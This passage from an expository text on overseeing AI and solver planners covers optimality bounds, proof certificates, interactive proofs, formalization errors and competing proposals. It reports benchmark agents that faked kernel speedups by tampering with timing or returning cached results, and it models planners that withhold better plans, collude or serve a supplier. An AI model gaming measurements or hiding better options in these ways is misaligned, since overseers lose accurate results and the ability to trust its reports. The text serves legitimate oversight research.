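A bound also helps an overseer spot false claims. Suppose the planner in the repair example proposes A, C and D, and claims that they are worth 95 points and fit into 10 days. No plan within the budget is worth more than 94, so the overseer knows the claim is false even before finding the mistake, which is that the three repairs take 11 days. The test catches only claims above the bound, so a looser bound lets more false claims through. If the planner claimed to have a plan worth 90, for example, the claim would pass, although no such plan exists.

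The manager could also have caught the error by adding up the days. A bound is more useful when the overseer can't check a claim so directly. For example, a kernel runs on the same machine that measures its running time. Lin and colleagues found that some agents got low measured times without writing faster code, for instance by interfering with the measurement or skipping required work. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for this kind of gaming.

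Other checks caught most of these submissions. The test system monitored each kernel as it ran, and a language model reviewed the code. A comparison with the hardware limit can't expose a kernel that cheats its way from ten times the minimum to three times, because three times the minimum is a possible result. For a similar reason, it makes sense to hide the bound from the planner, which could otherwise aim for a figure just short of it. In the Alibaba benchmark, Yang and colleagues hide the limits from the agents while the agents write their code.

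When a kernel appears to beat the limit, Lin and colleagues check both the kernel and the limit, because the mistake could be in either. SOLAR uses only the sizes of the tables, not the numbers in them. If many of the numbers are zeros or repeats, a legitimate program may be able to skip arithmetic that SOLAR counted as necessary.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge a result by its size alone. In early runs on one kernel, the agents sometimes reported false speedups of more than 1,000 times because the kernel was returning answers it had stored earlier. On a different kernel, the paper reports a speedup of 1,101 times as genuine.

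The second figure has a plausible explanation. The kernel's task is to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. If the list has no more than 2,048 items, a program can return all of them without calculating any scores, but the reference program calculates them anyway. A limit based on the reference program's operations could wrongly rule out this shortcut. To be safe, a bound must count only the work the task requires, which may be much less than the reference program does.

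### Plans made before the facts are known

Many plans depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as next month's demand or the weather. A planner then proposes a *policy*, a rule for what to do as the facts come in, and the overseer judges it by its average value over the possible futures. The overseer can get a bound by relaxing the condition that the planner doesn't know the future.

For example, suppose a maintenance team has time to service either the heating or the air conditioning before next week. The week is equally likely to be cold or hot.

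| Service | Value in a cold week | Value in a hot week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Air conditioning | 2 | 16 | 9 |

Servicing the heating is the best choice, with an average of 12. A team that knew the weather in advance would service the heating before a cold week and the air conditioning before a hot one, for an average of (20 + 16) ÷ 2 = 18. This is the perfect-foresight bound. No real policy can have a higher average, because a team that knows the weather can still make any choice it would have made without knowing.

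In this case the bound is loose. The best the team can do is 12, which is 33% below the bound of 18. The whole gap is the value of a weather forecast that nobody has. A manager who uses hindsight to decide what the team should have done each week is measuring the team against this bound, and will find an average loss of 6 points even if every decision was right.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, write that bounds of this kind are often quite weak. Balseiro and Brown (2019) explain that this is because perfect information is very valuable in many problems. Brown, Smith and Sun tighten the bounds by penalizing the imaginary planner for using that information.

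Suppose the planner loses 4 points for a choice that suits the weather and gains 4 points for one that doesn't. A real team has to make the same choice whatever the weather, so these adjustments average to zero and the value of every real policy stays the same. The planner with foresight now gets 20 − 4 = 16 in a cold week and 16 − 4 = 12 in a hot one, so the bound falls from 18 to their average, 14. If the adjustment is 6 points instead, the planner with foresight gets 14 in a cold week and 10 in a hot one, and the bound is 12, exactly what the best real policy achieves.

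Brown and colleagues prove that if the best achievable value is finite, some set of charges makes the bound exact. Constructing the charges used in their proof requires already knowing the optimal value, so analysts instead build charges from a rough estimate of what each situation is worth. A poor estimate loosens the bound, but the bound stays valid as long as the charges don't penalize any policy that works without foresight. Analysts can also reveal only part of the future to the planner. In an example about pricing stock options, Brown and colleagues reveal future interest rates and the stock's future volatility, but not its price.

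A computer generates many random futures. For each one, it finds the decisions that would have been best in hindsight, after subtracting the charges, and it averages the results to estimate the bound. This is often much easier than finding the best policy, because each future is a problem with no uncertainty. The computer also runs the proposed policy through simulated futures to estimate its average value. If the two averages are close, the overseer can accept the policy as good enough. If they are far apart, the overseer can ask for a better policy, a tighter bound or both. Both averages are estimated from a sample, so a very small difference between them may be noise.

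Brown and colleagues used this to judge ordering rules for a business that faces unknown and changing demand. The simplest rule ignores the effect of today's order on later periods, and more complicated rules look one or two periods ahead. The gap between a rule's performance and the bound helps in deciding whether the more complicated rules are worth using. They report tight bounds for relatively little extra computation in both of their applications.

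### Plans without a number to bound

All these methods need a written description of the possible plans and a number to maximize or minimize. The overseer can calculate what a staff-day is worth only because the manager has scored the repairs in points. If the planner proposes a new layout for a hospital ward or a reorganization of a large program, there may be no agreed score and no complete list of alternatives, so there is no optimization problem to relax. The overseer can sometimes still bound one part of the plan's value. For example, the hardware limit bounds a kernel's running time, but a kernel within 5% of that limit may still be hard for other engineers to understand and maintain.

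Like any other check, a bound also covers only what somebody wrote down. The team might get more than 94 points if a contractor offered a fifth repair or a cheaper way to do A.

### What a small gap leaves open

If the bound is tight and the gap is tiny, the plan's total value is settled, but other things people care about may not be. The clearest evidence comes from electricity markets.

In many of these markets, a central operator decides each day which generators will run in each hour of the next day. The generators' owners submit their costs and technical limits, and the operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand. For years, the only practical method at this scale was the one that produced the price of 8 for a staff-day. The operator's software sets a price for electricity in each hour, finds the best schedule for each generator at those prices, then adjusts the prices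 and repeats. The resulting schedule usually doesn't match demand exactly, so the software then repairs it.

*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) studied this method on a small system of 17 generators, using demand data from a Californian utility. It found that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual generators very different profits. A companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997), reports that the effect was especially bad for generators that often set the market's marginal cost. These generators are close to the line between running and idle, so one can replace another at little cost to the system.

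Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the test with 276 generators and real offers from the New England market. They also calculated the cheapest schedule, which cost about $8.07 million, so they could measure the actual distance of other schedules from the optimum. Their eleven other schedules cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more. In each of these, 109 to 141 generators earned a different surplus than in the cheapest schedule. One generator would have lost $18,499 in the cheapest schedule, while in the other eleven its result ranged from a loss of $1,183 to a gain of $4,187.

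Operators usually make up such losses with an extra payment, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. With these payments, a schedule 0.53% from the optimum changed the average generator's surplus by $973, while one 1.82% from the optimum changed it by only $845.

Sioshansi and colleagues then tried a newer method, which keeps improving a schedule and a bound until the two meet. Operators don't have time to let it finish on their full problems, so they use the best schedule it has found when time runs out. On the simplified New England problem, it found five schedules within 0.005% of the optimum before it reached the optimum. Two generators had submitted identical offers, and the optimal schedule treated them identically. In each of the five earlier schedules, one of the two ran at a loss and the other didn't.

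On a fuller version of the problem, the method went through 38 schedules before it found the best one, which had a total value of $10.87 million. One of the 38 fell about $14,000 short of that total and changed generators' surpluses by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour compared with the best schedule. A later one fell only $111 short but changed them by an average of 26 cents. A smaller gap in total value didn't reliably bring payments closer to those under the best schedule.

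There are two reasons for this. When two generators cost nearly the same to run, choosing one over the other barely changes the total cost but does change what their owners earn. The schedule also determines the market price in each hour, so swapping two generators can change what all the others earn. In all eleven schedules from the older method, the price in one evening hour was more than $45 per megawatt-hour higher than in the cheapest schedule.

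Eldridge and colleagues later showed that part of the problem comes from the way operators set prices. Both of the earlier studies took prices from whichever schedule the software had selected. An operator can instead calculate prices from a relaxed problem in which a generator can be partly switched on, so that prices don't depend on which near-optimal schedule the software finds. The operator still has to pick one schedule, but Eldridge and colleagues prove that the total shift in payments then has an upper limit, which can be quite small if the relaxation is close to the real problem.

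Outside a market there may be no payments to adjust. If the manager in the repair example accepts any plan with a gap of at most 15%, two plans pass. One consists of repairs B, C and D and scores 81 points, and the other consists of repairs A and B and scores 86. Someone waiting for repair A gets it only under the second plan. A planner with a reason to favor C and D can propose the first plan and still pass the test. If the manager cares who has to wait, the scores or the constraints have to reflect that.

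## Proofs that no better plan exists

In the repair example, the bound of 94 leaves open whether some plan beats A and B, which are worth 86 points. A proof by cases settles the question. Every plan either includes A or leaves it out:

- A plan with A has five staff-days left. Any two of the other repairs take at least six days, so only one fits. The most valuable is B, so the plan is worth at most 50 + 36 = 86.
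- A plan without A can at best include all the other repairs, which are worth 36 + 24 + 21 = 81.

So 86 is the most any plan can achieve, and A and B achieve it. The repairs can be combined in sixteen ways, but the proof needs only two cases because each argument covers every plan in its case. The manager can check the proof without knowing how the planner found it or the plan.

A *certifying algorithm* is a program that supplies evidence that each of its answers is correct. The user only has to trust the checker that verifies this evidence. The checker can be much simpler than the program, which may be long and full of clever shortcuts.

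### When the cases multiply

Two cases were enough because a simple bound showed that neither contained a better plan. If a case's bound is higher than the value of the best known plan, the planner has to split that case again, and each further split can double the number of cases.

Suppose the team has 39 days and forty possible repairs, each taking 2 days and worth 2 points. It can do 19 repairs, for 38 points. If it could also do half a repair on the last day, it would get 39 points, so the bound is 39. Splitting the plans by whether they include the first repair doesn't lower the bound, because the team can fill the 39 days with or without it. The bound stays at 39 until a case either includes 20 repairs, which would take 40 days, or leaves out 21, in which case the remaining 19 are worth only 38 points. The proof therefore has to decide on at least 20 repairs in every case, which requires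 at least 2²⁰ cases, or more than a million.

A different argument takes one line. Two-day repairs add up to an even number of days, so the team can use at most 38 of its 39 days and earn at most 38 points. The length of a proof can therefore depend greatly on the set of rules used. But if NP and coNP differ, as most specialists believe, no efficiently checkable set of rules keeps every proof short.

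Huge proofs already occur in practice. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, and competitions for them require a proof whenever a solver's answer is no. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest of these proofs are reaching a terabyte.

### Proving that a sequence of actions is the cheapest

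In many planning tasks, the planner has to find the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Dold and colleagues use one program to check the plan and its cost, and another, the verifier, to check the planner's certificate that no lower-cost plan exists. The verifier works from the original task and gets the cost from the first program, so the planner can't pass by misreporting the cost or by proving something about an easier task.

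The core of the certificate is a statement about which situations a plan can reach and how much time, or whatever else is being minimized, it takes to reach them. For example, suppose a technician has to drive from a depot to a site by one-way roads in as few hours as possible. The planner proposes a route through two towns, North and then South, which takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 hours. The certificate could state that the technician has driven for at least 0 hours when at the depot, at least 2 when at North, at least 3 when at South and at least 5 when at the site.

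The verifier needs proofs of three facts, which Dold and colleagues call lemmas. The *initial state lemma* is that the statement holds at the start. It does, because the technician starts at the depot with 0 hours. The *inductivity lemma* is that no action can make the statement false:

| Road | Least hours before | Hours on the road | Least hours after | Statement requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
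| Depot to North | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Depot to South | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| North to South | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| North to site | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| South to site | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The *goal lemma* is that the statement rules out reaching the goal for less than the claimed cost. It holds here because, under the statement, the technician cannot reach the site in less than 5 hours. The statement is true at the depot and remains true after travel along any road, so it is true wherever the technician goes, and no route to the site takes less than 5 hours. The verifier has shown this by checking each road once, without listing the routes.

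The statement can allow situations that never arise. It allows the technician to be at North after 3 hours, although the only road there takes 2. Such an *overapproximation* is harmless as long as the three lemmas still hold. But if the statement allowed the technician to be at South after 1 hour, the last road in the table would lead to the site after 3 hours, and the proof would fail.

A task with 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible states, too many to list in a table. The certificate therefore expresses the statement in formulas, each of which requires a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables to be at least some number. For each lemma, it includes a proof that a standard checker can confirm line by line. A proof step may divide a formula by a whole number and round. The one-line argument about the forty repairs uses this step.

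Dold and colleagues show how a planner can write the certificate while it searches with A*, a common method that always continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The estimate must never be too high. The certificate's statement covers the states that A* has explored, at the cost it found or more, and the states that it set aside because, based on the estimate, no plan through them could cost less than the proposal. The estimates therefore need proofs too. A common way to estimate the remaining cost is to ignore most of the facts and solve the smaller task that remains, which is a relaxation.

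Dold and colleagues want certificates to have five properties, which they take from earlier research:

- *Soundness*: if the verifier accepts the certificate, the plan is optimal.
- *Completeness*: every optimal plan has a certificate.
- *Efficient generation*: a planner can produce the certificate with a reasonable amount of extra work.
- *Efficient verification*: the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task and certificate.
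- *Generality*: many kinds of planner can produce such certificates.

Even a certificate that is efficient to verify can take a long time to check, because it can be exponentially larger than the task. Dold and colleagues prove that their certificates are sound, complete and efficient to verify, and they demonstrate that A* can generate them efficiently with two kinds of estimate. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the certificates are general.

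### What proofs cost

Dold and colleagues prove that writing the certificate slows A* by at most a constant factor, but a constant factor can be 1.1 or 50. Measurements on related solvers suggest that writing a proof usually takes little computation, while checking it often takes a lot.

*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tests a solver that tries to satisfy as many conditions in a list as possible. Writing proofs made the solver 19% slower on the median problem, but on a tenth of the problems it took more than 4.6 times as long. The solver's developers think checking the proofs takes too long for practical use.

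*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that producing proofs slowed another solver by a median of only 10.7%. Checking took almost six times as long as solving at the median, and the checker finished 712 of 741 proofs within ten hours. The proofs also exposed errors in other programs that the solver relies on for part of its work. Gurobi, the leading commercial program, wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four problems. Exact SCIP, which is designed to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results. An overseer who relies on a solver's result without a proof that no better plan exists therefore runs a small but real risk of error.

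People often trust a solver's answer without checking it. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) examines the search for circuits that use as few gates as possible to mix data inside ciphers. For one part of the AES encryption standard, researchers have reduced the count from 108 gates to 88 since 2001, most recently with help from OpenAI's models. Anyone can run the 88-gate circuit to check that it works, but no similar test can show that 87 gates are too few. Nobody has published a lower limit for that count, and simple counting shows only that at least 32 gates are needed, so 88 could be close to the best or far from it.

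Pandey had also accepted a solver's answers without proof for 121 results about much smaller circuits, and later went back to obtain proofs. An independent checker confirmed 111 of the results, and a counting argument settled the other 10. At the median, checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The median proof was about 1 megabyte, while the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check. These circuits have at most nine inputs, while cipher designers care about circuits with 32 or more. Pandey's search already fails at eleven inputs, so the obstacle for realistic circuits is finding a proof at all.

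The checker can contain errors too. Some checkers come with a machine-checked proof that they are correct, though the one Pandey used doesn't. *PBLean* (2026) describes how to turn a certificate into a theorem in Lean, so that the overseer relies on Lean's small core, but this takes roughly 200 times as much computation as getting a plain verdict from a separate checker.

### Questioning the planner instead of reading a proof

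An overseer who can't store or read a terabyte of proof may still be able to test the claim. In an *interactive proof*, the overseer asks a *prover*, in this case the planner, a series of partly random questions. An honest prover always passes if the claim is true, but if it is false, every prover fails with high probability, however much computing power it has. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that such a procedure exists for every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time, and it includes claims such as "no plan within the budget is worth more than 86".

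These proofs turn logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Adding up a formula's values over all combinations of 0 and 1 then counts the combinations that make it true, so the claim that no better plan exists becomes the claim that a certain sum is zero.

Suppose the planner proposes B, C and D, and falsely claims that no plan is worth more than 81. To keep the example small, take as given that any better plan must include B and leave out D. It must also include A, to be worth enough, and leave out C, to fit the budget. Let a be 1 if the plan includes A and 0 if it doesn't, and define c the same way for C. The formula "A and not C" becomes a(1 − c). Its sum over the four combinations of a and c is 1, because one better plan exists, but the planner claims that the sum is 0.

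In the *sum-check protocol*, the manager first asks the planner to add up only over c and give the result as a formula in a. The true answer is a(1 − 0) + a(1 − 1) = a. If the planner gave that answer, the manager would add its values at a = 0 and a = 1 and get 1, not the claimed 0. So the planner has to give a false formula, such as 2a − 1, whose values of −1 and 1 add up to 0.

The manager now picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random as the value of a, say 7. This value doesn't describe a plan, but the arithmetic still works. The planner's formula gives 13 and the true one gives 7. Both formulas are straight lines, the only kind the manager allows here, and two different lines cross at most once. These cross at a = 1, so the manager would have missed the lie with only one of the 101 possible numbers.

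The planner must now defend the false claim that 7(1 − c), added up over c = 0 and c = 1, is 13, when the true sum is 7. It offers a formula in c, perhaps 13 − 13c, whose values of 13 and 0 add up to the claimed 13. The manager picks another random number, say 3, and works out 7(1 − 3) = −14 without the planner's help. The planner's formula gives −26, so the manager rejects the claim. Each of the manager's two random picks has at most a 1 in 101 chance of letting the false claim survive, so the planner succeeds at most 2% of the time. Picking from a larger range of numbers makes this probability as small as the manager likes.

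With forty undecided repairs, the manager would go through forty such rounds instead of adding up a trillion terms. The planner may still have to do an enormous amount of work to answer. It must also give each formula before it knows the manager's next number, since otherwise it could choose a false formula that matches the true one at that number. The transcript is weak evidence for anyone else because they can't tell whether the manager chose the numbers at random.

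For a larger formula, the arithmetic produces high powers such as a⁹, which can let a false answer match the true one at more points. Couillard and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly replacing higher powers of a with a, which doesn't change the result when a is 0 or 1. With n variables, a formula of size s and a range of F numbers, their overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most 4ns ÷ F.

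The paper attributes the lack of practical use to the provers in earlier protocols, which went through every combination one by one. Its prover uses binary decision diagrams, which save work by merging combinations that lead to the same result. Answering the overseer's questions increases the prover's solving time by only a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, the program was competitive with leading solvers for its kind of logic problem, and the overseer's computing time was negligible. The probability of error was at most 1 in 10 billion, and repeating the questions reduces it further. The prover and overseer exchanged about a tenth as much data as current written proofs contain.

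But the protocol has to match how the prover searches, and Czerner and colleagues point out that no modern SAT solver is based on these diagrams. They devised the first interactive protocol for Davis-Putnam resolution, a classic way to show that a formula can't be true. To question one of today's best solvers, an overseer would probably need another protocol still. Debate between two AI systems, which the next section covers, applies a similar idea to questions that nobody knows how to turn into arithmetic.

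### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Overseers usually describe what they want in ordinary language, and someone has to turn that description into formulas before a solver can prove anything. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They gave three models 100 problems in scheduling, packing, routing and similar areas. For each problem, the model had to write a program that could solve many instances with different numbers. The final comparison covered 2,565 instances, each with a 256-second time limit.

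The models used three methods. They wrote their own search in Python, or they described the problem to OR-Tools, Google's exact solver, either through Python or in MiniZinc, a language designed for such descriptions. An exact solver stops only when it has proved its answer optimal or run out of time. A reference program then checked whether each answer met the constraints and, if the problem had an objective, whether it was optimal. When Wang and colleagues asked only for a correct program, these were the shares of returned answers that passed:

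| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 60.9% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| Exact solver through Python | 83.9% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Exact solver through MiniZinc | 88.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

Some instances got no answer, mostly because time ran out, and the table leaves them out. If they count as failures, the exact solver used through Python did best with every model, at 43.9%, 70.2% and 71.6%.

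With their own search, the models sometimes returned feasible answers that were worse than the optimum. With the exact solver, this almost never happened. Yet between 7.5% and 16.1% of its answers were wrong, mostly because they broke the rules of the original problem. For the exact solver through Python, Wang and colleagues examined 750 of the 837 failures of this kind, from the twelve problems that had the most. In all 750, the model had mistranslated the problem:

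- In 38%, it dropped one or two constraints from a long description.
- In 36%, it and the reference program interpreted the required output differently. The format was ambiguous, so the model may not deserve all the blame.
- In 16%, it mistook the problem for a more familiar one. In one case, it treated a shopper who can skip some markets as a traveler who has to visit every stop.
- In 10%, it misread a special marker in the data, such as a zero or a negative number.

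A certificate of optimality would not have exposed any of these mistakes, because the solver had correctly solved the problem it received. An overseer could have caught them by checking the answers against an independent list of the constraints.

A mistranslation that adds a constraint is harder to catch. Suppose the planner in the repair example wrongly writes that the team can't do both A and B. The solver then correctly proves that B, C and D are optimal under that constraint, and the plan fits the real budget. The plan passes both checks, but the manager loses five points. In the study, an error like this would have produced a feasible but suboptimal answer, so it must have been rare. But most of the study's problems came from standard collections, and everyday requests are probably less clearly written.

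Wang and colleagues also asked the models for faster programs. In 13.5% of the programs that used the exact solver through Python, the model added a limit that it hadn't proved, such as a cap on the objective. A wrong limit can exclude the best plan before the search begins. GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were usually correct, while DeepSeek-V3.2's often weren't. When asked for speed, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly solved 36.5% of instances, down from 43.9%.

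*RPX* (2026) presents a system that certifies how a model rewritten by an AI agent relates to the original formal model. An overseer can then read a simple version while the solver uses a faster one. Someone still has to compare the simple version with the original request, which is written in ordinary language.

Comparing results with outside ones can reveal errors that internal checks miss. Pandey set up a cipher's circuit problem with the wrong pattern of numbers. None of the internal checks could have caught this, because they all started from the same wrong pattern. The mistake was discovered because the method needed 134 gates, while the published figure was 121.

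*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check the translation. One model puts the formal version back into words, and another compares the result with the request. Two more do the same with the solution and look for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. Across five benchmarks, the system solved 64.3% of the problems, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier prompting method tested. On a set of industrial problems, it solved only 45%. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one would probably do better. Its verdict would still be a judgment about what the request means. A proof can't replace that judgment, because it starts from the formal model, which doesn't include the overseer's intention.

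## Competing proposals

An overseer who has no proof that a plan is the best can ask a challenger to propose a better one. If the planner in the repair example proposes B, C and D, the challenger can offer A and B, worth 86 points in 9 days, and the manager only has to compare the two plans.

The simplest version of this game has one round. The planner proposes a plan, the challenger sees it and may propose another, and the manager adopts the better one and rewards whoever proposed it. The planner gets only one chance, so if it holds back its best plan, it may lose to a challenger it could have beaten. If it mainly wants to win and doesn't know how good the challenger is, it should therefore offer the best plan it knows.

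The challenger is under less pressure to propose the best plan it has found, because it can see the plan it has to beat. Suppose the planner's best plan is A and C, worth 74. The challenger has found both of the better plans but prefers B, C and D, perhaps because its developer sells the parts for repair D. It can win with that plan without revealing A and B to the manager.

An unbeaten plan is therefore the best only among the plans that the strongest challenger found and was willing to propose. If every challenger misses the plan that combines A and B, the plan that combines B, C and D will stand, five points short of the optimum. At least one AI system tried and failed to improve on the 840-sphere arrangement in 12 dimensions before someone found room for another sphere. The game also fails if the planner and the challenger collude, because the challenger can withhold a better plan.

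### What a planner has to offer to win

*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) works out how much an overseer gains from having several planners. In its model, each planner has found some plans, and each plan has one value for the overseer and another for the planner. The overseer can check the value of any proposed plan but can't see the plans a planner withholds. It adopts one proposal, and the planner that made it gets its own value for that plan, while the others get nothing. The overseer can't pay planners for good results, so it can only accept or reject their proposals.

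If planners can see what their rivals have found, the one with the best plan only has to match the best plan any rival could offer. Suppose a planner knows the plans {A, B} and {B, C, D} and prefers the second. It can safely propose {B, C, D} if its rival has nothing better than {A, C}, but if the rival also knows {A, B}, the planner has to offer {A, B} or lose. The overseer is therefore sure to get a plan at least as good as the best one known to the second-best planner.

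This guarantee is strong when the planners are evenly matched. For example, suppose each planner finds ten plans, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. The averages are then:

| Planners | Best plan anyone found | Guaranteed to the overseer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.866 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 99% |

If one planner is far better than its rivals, competing with them gives it no reason to propose a better plan. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where any of its plans beats all of theirs, the overseer gains nothing by asking the others. A challenger should therefore be about as capable as the planner it challenges.

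The rule for breaking ties also affects which plan the manager gets. Suppose two planners both know two plans, AB (A and B) and BCD (B, C and D), and the manager prefers AB. Each planner gains 1 if the manager adopts its proposal of AB, and 3 if it is BCD. If the manager settles ties with a coin toss, both planners can propose BCD and expect to gain 1.5 each. Neither wants to switch, because AB would win for certain but gain it only 1. If the manager instead announces that ties go to the older planner, the newer one gains nothing by proposing BCD, so it switches to AB. The older planner then has to switch as well, and the manager gets the best plan.

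In practice, planners usually can't see what their rivals have found, and this uncertainty can lead them to offer worse plans. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which equally capable planners all propose the plan that is worst for the overseer. The worst plans for the overseer there are the most valuable to the planner. A better plan would win more often, but the planner would gain very little from winning with it. Bidders in a sealed auction make a similar calculation when they bid less than an item is worth to them.

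The overseer in these cases knows too little about the possible plans to set a minimum value in advance. As the planners find more plans, the worst ones get worse, and the overseer's loss can approach the whole range of possible values. The results are better when a plan's value to the planner is unrelated to its value to the overseer. Even then, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove only that offering the overseer's favorite plan is roughly in each planner's interest, and a planner may still sacrifice a fairly large amount by offering it.

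The argument that a planner will offer the best plan it knows works if winning matters much more to the planner than which plan it wins with. An overseer can help by giving the same reward for any winning plan, but this doesn't remove a preference among plans that the planner already has.

### More planners without more rivalry

An overseer who knows roughly what plans to expect can announce an acceptance threshold. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) study this case with planners that can't see each other's plans. They compare what the overseer gets on average with the ideal, the best plan any planner found. If the planners are symmetric, meaning they all draw on equivalent sets of possible plans, the overseer can secure a share of the ideal that approaches 1 as the number of planners grows.

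A simple case shows why. Suppose there are k planners, and the best plan each has found is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The overseer accepts only plans worth at least t. To be pessimistic, assume that every planner with an acceptable plan offers one worth exactly t. The chance that no planner has an acceptable plan is t^k, so the overseer gets on average

t × (1 − t^k).

This is largest when t^k = 1 ÷ (k + 1), which gives t × k ÷ (k + 1). The best plan anyone found is worth k ÷ (k + 1) on average, so the overseer gets a fraction t of that ideal.

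| Planners | Best threshold, and share of the ideal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 95% |

The 50% for a single planner matches a general guarantee in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), discussed below with thresholds. For symmetric planners in general, Bechtel and Dughmi prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times ln k ÷ k, and that in some cases no method can make it shrink faster than 1 ÷ k.

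Each planner in this calculation offers the worst plan that can still pass, without competing with the others. The overseer's share still rises with the number of planners, because the overseer can set a higher threshold and still expect someone to meet it. Bechtel and Dughmi show that this holds quite generally. They compare self-interested planners with hostile ones, which try to give the overseer as little as possible while keeping some chance of winning, and find that the best possible guarantee is the same for both. The benefit of more planners therefore comes largely from the larger pool of plans, and an overseer may gain as much from widening the search as from making the planners compete harder.

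Without symmetry, the overseer can't be sure of getting more than half of the ideal, however many planners there are, because one of them may hold all the good plans. Bechtel and Dughmi also assume that everyone knows how likely plans of each value are, that the planners can't collude and that the values of different plans are independent. Independence is doubtful for AI systems because copies of one model often propose similar plans. A hundred copies are as symmetric as planners can be, but they may be no more useful than a much smaller number of independent planners.

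Both models also assume that the overseer can check what a proposal is worth. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a reading list on this research, notes that this may be unrealistic for one-off decisions or where checking is expensive, as with government policy. If the overseer can only rule out whole categories of plans in advance, without checking the proposed plan's value, no method guarantees the overseer any fixed share of the ideal.

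### When the planners' biases cancel out

The analysis so far assumes that a planner gains only if the overseer adopts its own proposal. But a planner, or the company behind it, may gain or lose from what the overseer does, no matter who proposed it. For example, a company that sells parts for repair D profits whenever the overseer adopts a plan that includes D.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who talks with several AI systems that know things the user doesn't, and then decides what to do. Each AI's interests may differ a lot from the user's, but competition still protects the user if some weighted average of the AIs' interests comes close to the user's own. The set of all such averages is called the *convex hull* of the AIs' interests, so the condition is that the user's interests lie near this hull.

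Suppose the repair team's manager relies on two AI systems, one from the company that sells parts for A and one from the company that sells parts for D. Each AI values a plan at the manager's points, plus 10 if the plan includes its own company's repair and minus 10 if the plan includes the other company's.

| Plan | Manager | AI from A's supplier | AI from D's supplier | Average of the two AIs |
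|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86 | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| B, C and D | 81 | 71 | 91 | 81 |

Neither AI shares the manager's interests, but their biases cancel out, so the average of their scores matches the manager's score for every possible plan. Suppose the manager wrongly expects A to be worth only 40 points, and would therefore choose B, C and D. Both AIs know that A is worth 50. If one of them tells the manager, the manager switches to A and B and gains 5 points. The AI from A's supplier gains 25 and the other loses 15, so the AI from A's supplier has a reason to speak up, and the two won't both stay silent.

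The general proof uses the same idea. Information that helps the user raises the weighted average of the AIs' interests, so it must help at least one AI, and that AI would do better by revealing it. Such information therefore can't remain hidden in an equilibrium, where no AI can do better by changing its behavior alone.

If the weighted average is within ε of the user's interests for every action and situation, the user does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned AI. The result requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best decision. Collina and colleagues drop that requirement for a user who tests all the AIs in advance and then works only with the one that serves them best. The factor of 2 matters when plans are close in value. If the closest average is off by 3 points, the user could lose up to 6 under the guarantee, which is more than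 the difference between the two repair plans.

The condition fails if D's supplier makes both AIs. Each AI then values A and B at 76 and B, C and D at 91, and any average of their scores is the same. Either AI would lose 15 points by telling the manager the true value of A, so both stay silent and the manager loses 5 points. Adding ten more AIs from the same supplier would change nothing. The guarantee still applies, but every average is at least 10 points off the manager's score for some plan, so it only rules out losses of more than 20 points. A reward for proposing the winning plan could persuade an AI to reveal A's true value, but only if the reward were worth more than 15 points to that AI.

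Biases that cancel out also aren't enough if the AIs ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' interests add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney designs an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who resolves ties in the defendant's favor, acquits.

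The judge's average score is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. A prosecutor who took the defense into account would reveal the truth, because that would win a conviction in every guilty case instead of half of them.

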